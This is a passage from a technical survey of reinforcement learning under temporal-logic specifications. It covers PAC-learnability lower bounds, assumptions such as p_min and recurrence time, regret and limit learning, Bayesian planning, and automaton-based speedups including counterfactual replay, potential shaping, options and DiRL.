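There may be no best policy. Suppose an agent chooses a or b at each step, where a earns 1 and b earns 0, and the accepting condition requires b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that satisfies the condition can earn a discounted reward arbitrarily close to 100 but never reach it. An agent that chooses a for 1,000 steps and b afterwards earns about 99.996, and one that waits longer earns slightly more. The learner can therefore only look for policies that are nearly optimal in the second objective.

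Hahn and colleagues reduce both objectives to one total reward with two copies of the product. In the first copy, the agent collects the machine's rewards and moves to the second copy with probability 1 − λ at each step, where λ is the discount factor. This has the same effect as discounting. The second copy uses the terminal-state scheme with parameter ζ and gives a single reward f on reaching the terminal state. For ζ close to one, the total is approximately the discounted reward plus f times the satisfaction probability.

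If f is large enough, the agent never gives up any probability of success for extra reward. The required size of f depends on the greatest possible difference in discounted reward between two policies, divided by the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, f would have to be about 10,000. The learner again doesn't know the gap, and ζ needs its own threshold once f is fixed.

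In nine case studies, the values Q-learning found agreed with exact calculations from the known models. Six of the studies used f = 10, but one whose product had only six states used f = 500, so a small environment doesn't imply that a small f is enough.

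## What can be guaranteed from a finite number of samples

None of the methods described so far comes with a bound on how much training it needs. A user limited to a fixed amount of training may therefore want to know whether any algorithm could have such a bound.

### The PAC guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The user chooses an error ε, such as 0.05, to allow for slightly inaccurate estimates, and a failure probability δ, such as 0.01, to allow for unlucky samples. The algorithm observes N transitions and returns a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's probability of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the highest achievable.

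Yang and colleagues require N to be bounded in advance by a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. The polynomial may depend on the formula, but it has to work for every environment of that size and every labelling. The learner may sample any action in any state without travelling there, so an impossibility result for it also applies to a robot that can only step and reset.

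PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward and for reward over a fixed number of steps, because a small error in the transition probabilities changes these quantities only a little. In the patrolling robot example, however, a small error can greatly change the probability of satisfying G ¬stairwell.

### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two buttons, and the formula is F charger. In building 1, each press of the left button moves the robot to a charging room with probability p, and each press of the right button drops it into a cellar with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In building 2 the buttons are swapped. The robot can never leave the charging room or the cellar. In both buildings the best policy always presses the button that leads to the charging room and succeeds with probability 1.

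This is the pair of MDPs that Yang and colleagues use, in different dress. Their proof has three steps.

1. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. Some press eventually has an effect, and at that moment the policy is pressing either the left button, which is right in building 1, or the right button, which is right in building 2. A policy with memory does no better, because by the time it learns something the outcome is permanent. For ε below 0.5, no policy is near-optimal in both buildings.
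2. As long as no press has had an effect, the samples have the same distribution in both buildings, so the algorithm returns the same policies with the same probabilities. In at least one building, it therefore fails at least half the time.
3. The probability that N samples contain no effective press is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The failure probability in one of the buildings is therefore at least half of that. Requiring it to be at most δ gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

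With p = 10⁻⁸, a million samples have at most about a 1% chance of revealing the difference, so the algorithm picks the wrong button almost half the time in one of the buildings. For δ = 0.1, the bound requires about 161 million samples. Any fixed number of samples is too few when p is small enough, even though the environment has only three states and two actions, so no function of the allowed quantities, polynomial or not, can bound N.

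### Why the result covers every infinite-horizon formula

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of labels is enough to determine whether it is satisfied. To extend the argument beyond F charger, they show that every non-finitary formula has an "uncommittable word", an infinite label sequence that ends in a repeating block. After any number of repetitions, switching to one particular different ending changes whether the sequence satisfies the formula.

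For GF charger, the sequence with "charger" at every step is such a word. It satisfies the formula, but a sequence in which the label disappears for good, however late, violates it. In the two buildings for this formula, the lobby and one of the rooms have the label "charger" and the other room does not. The robot reads "charger" at every step while the buttons have no effect, and whether it satisfies the formula depends on which room it finally enters. Each policy has the same probability of satisfying GF charger here as of satisfying F charger in the original pair, so the same lower bound holds.

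The existence of such words follows from a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. If no accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting cycle, a sequence is certain to succeed once it reaches an accepting cycle. A finite prefix can then always prove success, so the formula is a guarantee formula. Every formula outside that class therefore has an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle, and repeating the accepting cycle gives the uncommittable word. A symmetric argument gives an uncommittable rejecting word for every formula that is not a safety formula. Only finitary formulas are both guarantee and safety formulas.

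At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved a related theorem, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their example is essentially the hall in which the robot can park or patrol, with an unknown risk of falling. They count the policies that are not near-optimal among those an algorithm outputs during an endless run, whereas Yang and colleagues count the samples taken before a single output. Yang and colleagues point out that this difference is inessential. A more important difference is that the theorem of Alur and colleagues shows only that some safety formula is not learnable, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each non-finitary formula separately.

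To see the effect in practice, they ran fifteen algorithms from the Mungojerrie toolbox, combining five reward schemes with three learning rules, on F h in the two-button environment. They varied the probability p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and for each setting estimated how often the algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. For every p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but it rose later for smaller p, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies. They describe the growth in the number of samples needed as exponential. However, p shrank by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so a sample count proportional to 1/p would look the same.

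### Formulas with a deadline

F charger has no deadline, so pressing a button that works once in a hundred million presses can still satisfy it, though a user might reasonably not care about such a button. If the user wants the charger within 100 steps, the formula should include that deadline, which makes it finitary.

For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues obtain the guarantee by forming the product of the MDP and a finite automaton that decides the formula within some horizon H. They give a reward of 1 for success and apply a known PAC algorithm for fixed-horizon rewards. Very rare transitions no longer matter because they are unlikely to occur within H steps. For example, at p = 10⁻⁸, a hundred presses have about a one-in-a-million chance of having an effect, so both buttons are near-optimal for the 100-step formula.

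The resulting bound is polynomial but large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is |S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε, where |S| is the number of product states. For the three-by-three grid with four actions, an automaton with 100 states to count time, H = 100 and ε = 0.1, the second term alone is about 3 × 10¹⁵ transitions.

In 2023 the same three researchers gave a more general sufficient condition, uniform continuity. An objective assigns a score to each infinite run, and it is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, some fixed number of initial steps determines every run's score to within that tolerance. They proved that uniformly continuous objectives are PAC-learnable in terms of samples, and that computable objectives are learnable even when computing time counts. An objective is computable if a program can approximate the score as closely as desired from a finite part of the run. A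 formula's score is either 1 or 0, so determining it to within 0.1 determines it exactly, and the uniformly continuous formulas are exactly the finitary ones.

The reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues meets this condition for fixed discount factors. It discounts later rewards at every step, so later steps matter less and less and the objective is learnable. With their discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999, however, the influence of the remaining steps can take about 460,000 steps to fall below 0.01. The terminal-state scheme fails the condition because it does not discount the time between accepting transitions. A run can go any number of steps without an accepting transition and still reach the full score of 1, so the score is not continuous.

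Yang and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that all such relaxed objectives, including the terminal-state scheme, are PAC-learnable at fixed parameters. The two buildings are a counterexample for that scheme. If every step in the charging room gives an accepting transition and no step in the lobby or cellar does, the learner's value is 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one at every ζ. The lower bound then applies unchanged.

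### What extra knowledge buys

The guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows something about the transition probabilities. The available results differ in what they ask for.

Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the learner knows which transitions have non-zero probability. In the two buildings, this would reveal at once which button leads to the charger. In general, the learner can compute the accepting end components before taking any sample, and it only has to estimate the probabilities of reaching them. Those estimates still require samples. Suppose each button can lead to either room, with probabilities 2p and p for one button and p and 2p for the other. Swapping the buttons leaves the transition structure unchanged, but one button succeeds with probability 2/3 and the other with 1/3, so the learner must still see an effective press to tell them apart. Fu and Topcu's sample bound is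 polynomial in the size of the product, 1/ε, 1/δ and a time horizon after which the probabilities have nearly settled. The learner cannot get this horizon from a floor plan, though a floor plan may supply the structure.

Other algorithms assume a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) used this assumption for reaching a goal and described an extension to LTL. Ashok and colleagues (2019) used it in a method that can stop at any time, and Voloshin and colleagues (2022) used it for a learner that can sample any state directly.

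Suppose the robot only has to reach a charger in the building with the ramp (success probability 0.9) and the lift (0.001 per step of waiting), and the ramp succeeded in 900 of 1,000 trials. The method of Ashok and colleagues keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each state's value. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, gives a margin of 0.051 at 99% confidence. The method subtracts this margin from each observed frequency and counts the unassigned probability as failure in the lower estimate and as success in the upper one, so the ramp's value lies between about 0.85 and 0.95.

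Waiting is harder, because until the lift comes, waiting looks like a loop without an exit. If an exit exists, its probability is at least p_min, so the learner misses it in n attempts with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.001, the learner can rule out a lift at 99% confidence after 4,603 waits without one, and give waiting the value 0. If the lift's true probability is 0.001 but the user sets p_min to 0.01, the learner rules out a lift after only 459 waits. With probability 0.63 no lift has come by then, and the robot takes the ramp with an apparently sound interval of 0.85 to 0.95, although the true optimum is 1. Setting p_min too low is safe but requires more samples.

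Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, work out how many samples of each relevant action this approach needs in the worst case:

32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε² · p_min²ʳ)

Here, cutting off all runs after r steps introduces an error of at most ε/4, and δ_P is the tolerated failure probability for a single transition. The power of p_min appears because, in the proof, an error in one transition can grow by a factor of 1/p_min at every step back from the goal. With p_min = 0.1, r = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ_P = 0.001, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁶. The method of Ashok and colleagues can stop earlier and return its current interval, but in the worst case that interval runs from 0 to 1.

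A user can know p_min for a protocol that tosses coins or a simulator whose designer set the noise, because the probabilities are specified. For a physical robot, there is no obvious smallest probability for events such as a wheel slipping or someone leaving a door open.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a run covers a recurrent set. For a fixed memoryless policy on the product, it is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T has visited every state of some recurrent set twice. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such T over all memoryless, deterministic policies.

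After T steps, a run's observed transitions usually show where the run will stay forever. To estimate a fixed policy's satisfaction probability, the learner can build a graph of each run's transitions, find the part that the run did not leave, and check whether that part is accepting. Stopping each run after T steps causes an error of at most ε. With ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, sampling adds at most another ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, this takes about 26,500 runs of T steps each.

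The algorithm of Perez and colleagues divides state-action pairs into known ones, which it has sampled k times, and unknown ones, which its model treats as leading straight to success. The best policy in this model therefore either is good or reaches unknown pairs and collects the missing samples. The algorithm follows this policy for T steps, resets, updates the model, and repeats until the policy can reach no unknown pair within T steps. With k large enough that each estimated probability is within ε/(|S|T) of its true value, the returned policy is within 6ε of the optimum with high probability. The total number of samples is polynomial in T, |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ.

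Polynomial bounds can still be expensive. For ten product states, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the required precision is one in a million, and Hoeffding's inequality asks for about 4 × 10¹² samples per pair. The user also has to supply T, which covers even policies that nobody would consider, so one slow corner of the environment can determine it. Perez and colleagues bound T using p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

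With ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10¹². The proof assumes that a path of |S| steps can visit every state, which is false for a hall with many dead-end rooms because the robot has to return to the hall between rooms. The bound is so loose that it may hold anyway, but it is better read as an indication of scale.

Svoboda and colleagues (2024) require only a bound on how long successful runs take. The expected conditional distance is the expected number of steps to the goal among the runs that reach it. Suppose a near-optimal policy has an expected conditional distance of at most D. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of its successful runs need more than D/ε steps. The learner can therefore look for the best policy with a deadline of D/ε steps, which is a finitary problem, and lose at most a further ε in success probability. They also prove lower bounds showing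 that information of this kind is necessary. A user may well know D roughly, for example that a delivery normally takes a few minutes. If no near-optimal policy meets this estimate, the learner finds the best policy among the faster ones, which is often acceptable in practice but is not the same as maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula.

| Known quantity | How the proof uses it | Could a user know it? |
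|---|---|---|
| Transition structure and a time horizon (Fu and Topcu) | finds accepting end components without sampling | structure sometimes, horizon seldom |
| Lower bound on p_min (Ashok and colleagues) | limits how long an exit can stay hidden | for designed randomness, yes; for physical systems, rarely |
| ε-recurrence time (Perez and colleagues) | makes T steps representative of the infinite run | seldom, since it covers every memoryless policy |
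| Expected conditional distance (Svoboda and colleagues) | turns the task into one with a deadline | roughly, from experience with the task |

### Counting what is lost while learning

A user may care about performance during training rather than about getting one good policy at the end. The regret after K episodes is the total gap, summed over episodes, between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy in use. An algorithm is regret-free if its regret grows more slowly than K, so that the average gap per episode tends to zero.

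Majumdar and colleagues gave the first regret-free algorithm for LTL in 2025. Its core handles tasks of the form "reach this set and avoid that one". The learner can reduce any LTL formula to such a task once it knows the transition structure. Majumdar and colleagues again assume a known bound on p_min so that this structure can be learned.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may return bad policies infinitely often. For example, one that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a regret of about 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode, but it never stops failing. Unlike convergence in the limit, though, a regret bound limits the total loss after any finite number of episodes.

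Counting episodes can also hide how many steps learning takes. If an episode in the two-button building lasts until a press has an effect, one episode is enough to learn which button is right. The learner's regret is therefore at most 1, but at p = 10⁻⁸ that episode takes 100 million steps on average.

### Learning in the limit

Without any knowledge of the environment, an algorithm can still learn policies whose satisfaction probabilities converge to the optimum with probability 1. Le and colleagues proved this for all omega-regular objectives, using their translation into average reward. In a finite MDP, there is a discount factor beyond which the best policy for discounted reward is also best for average reward. This value is unknown, so the algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems with increasing accuracy and confidence, using discount factors that approach one.

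Palasamudram and colleagues work directly with the probability of reaching a goal, without rewards. At stage k, their algorithm guesses that p_min is at least 2⁻ᵏ and sets both the error ε_k and the failure probability δ_k to 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates the environment N_k times, collapses the apparent end components into single states, computes lower and upper estimates as in the method of Ashok and colleagues, and outputs a policy π_k. It then moves to stage k + 1.

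1. From some stage on, the guess is no larger than the true p_min. From then on, if N_k is large enough, π_k is within ε_k of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ_k. A suitable N_k exists because random exploration gives every reachable transition some chance of appearing in each simulation.
2. As in the argument for the terminal-state scheme, there is a positive gap, here called ε_diff, between the best value of a memoryless, deterministic policy and the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, a policy within ε_k of the optimum is exactly optimal.
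3. The failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1. After the last failure, every policy is optimal.

In the building with the ramp and the lift, the guess at stage 1 is 0.5, and a learner that tolerates a 1% error rules out the lift after seven fruitless waits. The guess first falls below 0.001 at stage 10. The gap between the lift and the ramp is 0.1, and ε_k falls below it at stage 4, so the guarantee begins at stage 10, when both conditions hold. The failure probabilities from that stage on add up to about 0.002, so the robot waits for the lift at every stage from the tenth with a probability of at least 99.8%.

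This result is stronger than the convergence that Le and colleagues prove, because the policies eventually become exactly optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the method extends to all omega-regular objectives, because the set of states from which success is certain depends only on the transition structure, and the remaining problem is to reach that set. The transition structure is also unknown, so the learner would have to infer it using the same guesses for p_min.

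The learner cannot tell when it has reached stage 10, because that number depends on p_min and ε_diff, which it does not know. No other algorithm could tell either. Suppose an algorithm eventually stops in every environment and returns a policy within 0.1 of the optimum, with an error rate of at most 10%. In a third building, where neither button ever does anything, every policy is optimal because all have satisfaction probability 0. The algorithm must still stop there, say within n presses in 99% of cases. If p is small enough, n presses in the first two buildings will almost certainly have no effect either. The algorithm then sees the same data as in the third building, stops as early, and picks the wrong button about half the time in one of the first two, which violates the 10% limit on errors.

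A user who knew a few facts about the environment could bound the stage in advance. For environments in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, Palasamudram and colleagues prove that ε_diff is at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|), where D is the largest common denominator of any action's transition probabilities. For a grid with nine cells, four actions and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, D is 10 and the bound is about 10⁻⁹⁹. The error ε_k does not fall below this bound until stage 330.

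The method did much better in experiments than these figures suggest. On nine standard verification benchmarks with ten trials each, the policies' values stopped changing after a median of two stages.

| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
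| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

Suppose the seven-state benchmark has three actions, a tenth of the moves are random, and seven steps are enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. The formulas in the proof then give about 10²¹ simulations for stage 1, whereas the experiment needed 55 samples. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large" and replace it with one that grows quadratically in k. They also end a simulation when it stops finding new states, and end training when the estimates stop improving. These changes make the program usable, but the proof does not cover them.

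The theory does not explain the early success either. At stage 2 the guess for p_min and the tolerated error are both 0.25, so the guarantee usually does not apply yet. The maximum satisfaction probability was 1 in six of the nine benchmarks and 0 in a seventh, where every policy was therefore optimal from the start. On the Rabin benchmark the algorithm found an optimal policy after seeing only 3.9% of the states. The estimates took far longer to settle than the policies, and on the philosophers benchmark they began to converge only around stage 16. The experimenters could see the early success because they knew the true optimum, but a user who relied on the estimates would have had to wait for them to converge.

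### A prior in place of a worst case

The PAC guarantee has to hold in every environment, including one built to mislead the learner. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it after each observation. In the two-button lobby, a learner whose prior gives both buildings equal probability assigns each button a 0.5 probability of success until a press has an effect. This probability accurately reflects the information available to the learner, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the actual building.

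*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) combines this idea with an LDBA. Each state of the product contains the environment state, the automaton state and the learner's current belief about the transition probabilities. The value of an action therefore includes what the learner would find out by taking it, and the best policy in the product balances exploration against immediate progress. For small state spaces, the belief consists of transition counts, and for continuous ones, it assigns a probability to each neural network in an ensemble.

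The product has too many beliefs to solve exactly, so before each move the algorithm draws environments from its belief, simulates possible futures in them, and builds a search tree from the results. The search tracks the automaton and cuts off a branch when it reaches an automaton state from which acceptance is impossible.

On a slippery ten-by-ten grid, Hau and Abate compared their method with the model-free method of Hasanbeig and colleagues. When the task was to reach two goals in sequence while avoiding an area, their method satisfied the formula in 99.4% of tests after 75 training episodes, against 96.8% after 125 for the model-free method. For three goals in sequence, both exceeded 99% after the same numbers of episodes, but the new method's success fell to 7.8% when its search ignored the automaton state. Hau and Abate also tested replacing the planned action with the second-best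 one whenever the model predicted too high a risk of an immediate violation. This reduced violations during 40 training episodes from 21.5 to 18.7. Comparing the methods by episodes favours the new one, because it does a lot of simulated planning between real steps.

For formulas over infinite runs, the prior that the designer chooses before training affects what can be concluded from the data, as well as how fast the robot learns. Suppose the robot patrols 1,000 times without falling down the stairs. If its prior for the risk per patrol is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected risk is now about 0.001. But this prior gives no weight to a risk of exactly zero, so the probability that endless patrolling is safe stays at 0 however many patrols pass without a fall. If the prior instead gives a weight of one half to a risk of zero, the same 1,000 patrols raise that probability to 99.9%.

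Hau and Abate's planner avoids this difficulty by searching only to a limited depth and maximizing discounted rewards for visits to accepting sets, so it also inherits the preference for speed that discounting introduces. On the task of visiting two places infinitely often, they report the number of rounds completed in a test (4.5, against 3.9 for the model-free method) rather than a satisfaction probability. They give no bound on the number of samples.

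## Using the automaton to learn faster

Even with a correct reward scheme, a learner can go a very long time without seeing any reward. Suppose the delivery robot has to visit five rooms in a fixed order, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it completes the tour. The automaton has five states, q₁ to q₅, where qᵢ means that room i is next. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, the product has 2,000 state-action pairs instead of 400. If the Q-table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the robot first completes the tour by chance. If random wandering reaches each room in time with probability 0.05, the first complete tour takes about 3.2 million episodes on average.

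The learner has no model of the building, but it has the complete automaton, and several methods use the automaton to learn from fewer samples. These methods do not remove the barriers described in the previous section. In the two-button lobby, for example, the automaton for F charger has a single unfinished state, so it gives no information about which button works.

### Replaying each step from every automaton state

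The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the automaton's state, so one real step shows what the same action would have done in every automaton state. After action a moves the environment from s to s′, the learner computes, for every automaton state q, the next automaton state q′ and the reward r that the new label would have produced. It then applies the usual Q-learning update to Q((s, q), a) with reward r and next state (s′, q′). Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines in *Reward Machines* (2020).

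Suppose the robot has not yet found room 1 and strays from room 4 into room 5, next door. Some time later, still in q₁, it steps from the hall into room 4. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all entries initially zero, the two steps have these effects:

| Automaton state | Room 4 to room 5 | Hall to room 4 |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | stays in q₁, entry 0 | stays in q₁, entry 0 |
| q₂ | stays in q₂, entry 0 | stays in q₂, entry 0 |
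| q₃ | stays in q₃, entry 0 | stays in q₃, entry 0 |
| q₄ | stays in q₄, entry 0 | moves to q₅, entry 0.225 |
| q₅ | tour ends with reward 1, entry 0.5 | stays in q₅, entry 0.225 |

Ordinary Q-learning would have updated only the first row. With replay, the robot has a useful estimate for the end of the tour before it has completed the beginning.

The imagined steps do not change the optimum. Each one has the transition probabilities of the product MDP, and Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the best policy from data that a different policy produced. The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan therefore still applies.

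Toro Icarte and colleagues compared replay with Q-learning on the plain product. In an office grid with four tasks and 60 trials, replay quickly reached optimal behaviour and did far better than the baseline. The gap was larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, where rewards were rarer. But replay helps only if the observed steps would earn a reward in some automaton state. It helped little when a simulated running robot had to pass five points in a line and earned its large reward only at the last, because a robot that never gets that far takes no step that would earn the large reward in any state. The robot reached the last point in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably.

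An LDBA also lets the agent jump between automaton states without moving. Voloshin and colleagues extend replay to these jumps by adding one to the data for every visited environment state and every automaton state with a jump. This needs no environment step because the outcome of a jump is known. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly using the rewards of whole runs, they replay complete runs from each automaton state and insert jumps at every possible moment. For FG a, a single run of 100 steps gives about a hundred versions that differ only in when the jump occurs. The policy chose the robot's moves while in a different automaton state, so these imagined runs do not have the distribution that a policy-gradient method assumes. The method has to correct for this, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover it. In the experiments, replay clearly improved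 learning everywhere except in the driving simulator, although the evidence is learning curves rather than measured satisfaction probabilities.

Shao reports the clearest numbers, for a method that first appeared in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023). On an eight-by-eight frozen lake, the agent must keep returning to one of two camps and never fall into a hole, but it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Replay lets the agent learn about both camps from every step. With it, the method converged to the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the methods of Hahn, Bozkurt and Hasanbeig and their colleagues had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.

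Replay multiplies the number of updates per step by the number of automaton states, which can be large, and some of the imagined combinations may never occur. In Shao's office task, six million steps took 171 seconds with the counter-based reward alone and 236 seconds with replay added, but replay cut the time to reach the optimal policy from 97 seconds to 28. On a physical robot, where moving takes much longer than calculating, the extra updates would hardly matter.

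### Rewards for getting closer to acceptance

A designer can also pay the agent for progress through the automaton. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Over T steps, the discounted additions are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀.

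The intermediate potentials cancel. In an infinite run, γᵀΦ_T goes to zero if Φ is bounded, so the additions sum to −Φ₀ whatever the agent does.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small environment in which the agent can choose the next label, calculate the value v of each state, and set Φ = −v. If the only reward is 1, given on completion, v is γᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of machine transitions still needed. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 when the agent has no coffee and 1 when it is carrying coffee.

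The shaped rewards give the robot 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step carrying it. Touching the plant, which ends the episode in failure, gives 0.9 or 1. Rewarding failure does no harm because every run that starts without coffee receives the same 0.9 in total. For example, a robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9.

This changes if a time limit ends the episode and the learner treats the last step as final. Suppose the limit is ten steps. A robot that searches carefully delivers the coffee at step 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never finds any. A successful search receives 0.39 for the delivery and 0.9 from shaping. A failed search receives only 0.59 from shaping, because the limit cuts off the later shaping rewards. Searching has an expected return of about 0.73, while touching the plant at once returns 0.9, so the robot goes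 to the plant and its satisfaction probability drops from 0.2 to 0.

The designer can fix this by setting the potential to zero at the time limit, which gives every failed search the missing 0.31. Alternatively, the learner can treat the limit as an interruption and still add the estimated value of the next state to its target.

Discounting only at accepting visits, as in eventual discounting, causes a similar error even without a time limit. The shaping term then has to use each step's own discount. The leftover in a failing run with N accepting visits is γᴺ times its final potential, which does not go to zero. Suppose the robot has to repeat the five-room tour forever, success is worth 1 after scaling, and the potential of qᵢ is (i − 1)/5. A robot that visits four rooms and then parks gets 0.8. A policy that tours forever with probability 0.7, and otherwise falls into a stairwell with potential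 0, gets 0.7 on average. So the agent parks and never satisfies the formula. A second discount factor on ordinary steps, as in the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, makes the leftover go to zero eventually. With average reward, the problem does not arise, because a bounded leftover divided by a growing number of steps goes to zero.

In the tests by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping improved both plain Q-learning and replay in the grid worlds. In a continuous world of moving coloured balls, shaping made every method worse when one network had to learn ten tasks. The potential also doesn't depend on the building's layout, so a machine state one transition from completion gets a high value even if the last room is far away or behind a locked door.

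### One policy for each edge of the automaton

The agent can learn a separate policy for each transition between automaton states, such as "fetch the coffee" and "bring it to the office", instead of learning the whole tour at once. Such a policy, together with rules for when it may start and when it stops, is called an option. Toro Icarte and colleagues train the option for a transition by adding a bonus for reaching its target state and, if desired, a penalty for reaching any other. A higher-level policy then learns which option to run next. The agent trains all options at the same time by replaying past experience.

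Each option maximizes the probability of completing its own edge, regardless of what comes afterwards, so the combined policy can be suboptimal. Suppose the robot can get coffee in the kitchen with certainty, but the only way from there to the office is a ramp that it climbs safely with probability 0.5. It can also get coffee in the lounge with probability 0.9, and from there it always reaches the office. The best policy for the edge "fetch the coffee" goes to the kitchen, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. The higher-level policy cannot correct this, because only one edge leads from "no coffee" to "carrying". Giving the two coffee machines different labels would help, but the designer would have to foresee the problem.

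In the office grid, options learned faster than replay at first but settled on worse policies. In one task, the simulated running robot had to shuttle between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, replay completed about nine laps and options about six, because each option made the robot run at full speed and overshoot the turning point. Options did best on the straight course with five points, where running at full speed is close to optimal throughout, and reached the end in fewer than 90 steps.

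*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, a method that turns a task into a graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks with safety constraints. Each edge has weight −log P, where P is the estimated probability that the policy for that edge succeeds. Adding the weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so DiRL chooses the path with the lowest total weight, which has the highest estimated probability of success.

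In the DiRL paper's example, an agent in a building of nine rooms has to reach the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. No direct route leads from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, but this cannot be inferred from the specification. Suppose the learned policies reach the bottom-right room with probability 0.95 and the top-left room with probability 0.9. DiRL explores the bottom-right room first because its probability is higher, and trains a policy from there to the top-right room, which fails. It then trains one from the top-left room, which succeeds with probability 0.8, say, and returns that path with a success probability of 0.72. The search follows Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and trains the policy for an edge only when it needs that edge's success probability. Each policy is trained from the states that the earlier policies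 on the path reach, so that it is not tested in situations it was not trained for.

Jothimurugan and colleagues show that this aims to maximize a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, which can be less than the probability itself, because a fixed path cannot react to events. For example, if one of two doors is locked at random each day and the agent sees which only when it reaches the hall, a path through one door succeeds half the time, while a policy that chooses in the hall could always succeed. The coffee problem also remains, since each edge policy still maximizes only its own success.

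The experiments used continuous versions of the rooms task and a simulated robot arm that moves a block. DiRL outperformed four other methods for learning from specifications and one general hierarchical method, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the specification. Part of the method assumes a simulator that can restart from any state already visited, which is seldom possible with a physical robot. The specification language covers only tasks that end, so it cannot express GF charger.

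### Exploring towards progress

Most random actions make no progress in the automaton, so Kantaros and Wang (2024) split exploration into two parts. With probability δₑ the agent acts uniformly at random. With probability δ_b it selects an automaton transition that leads closer to acceptance, uses a transition model estimated from its own samples to find a route to a place with the required label, and takes the action most likely to follow that route. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. The agent learns its policy by Q-learning and uses the estimated model only for exploration.

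For example, suppose a robot starts at the left-hand wall of a corridor and the next room is ten moves to the right. If it moves left or right with equal probability, staying put when it hits the wall, it takes 110 steps on average to arrive. If half of its moves instead follow the bias, it takes 19. For a corridor of 100 moves, the averages are 10,100 and 199. This assumes that the robot has already found the room, since it cannot plan a route to an undiscovered label from samples.

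The exploration rule changes which data the agent sees but not the values Q-learning converges to, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state it visits, which the uniform part of the rule ensures. When training is limited, however, the bias can mislead the agent. If the shortest way to acceptance is a ramp that often ends in a stairwell, the agent will gather most of its data on the ramp and little on a safe detour. Kantaros and Wang report much faster learning than with uniform exploration, and the advantage grew with the size of the environment and the complexity of the task.

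### Remembering which accepting sets the run has visited

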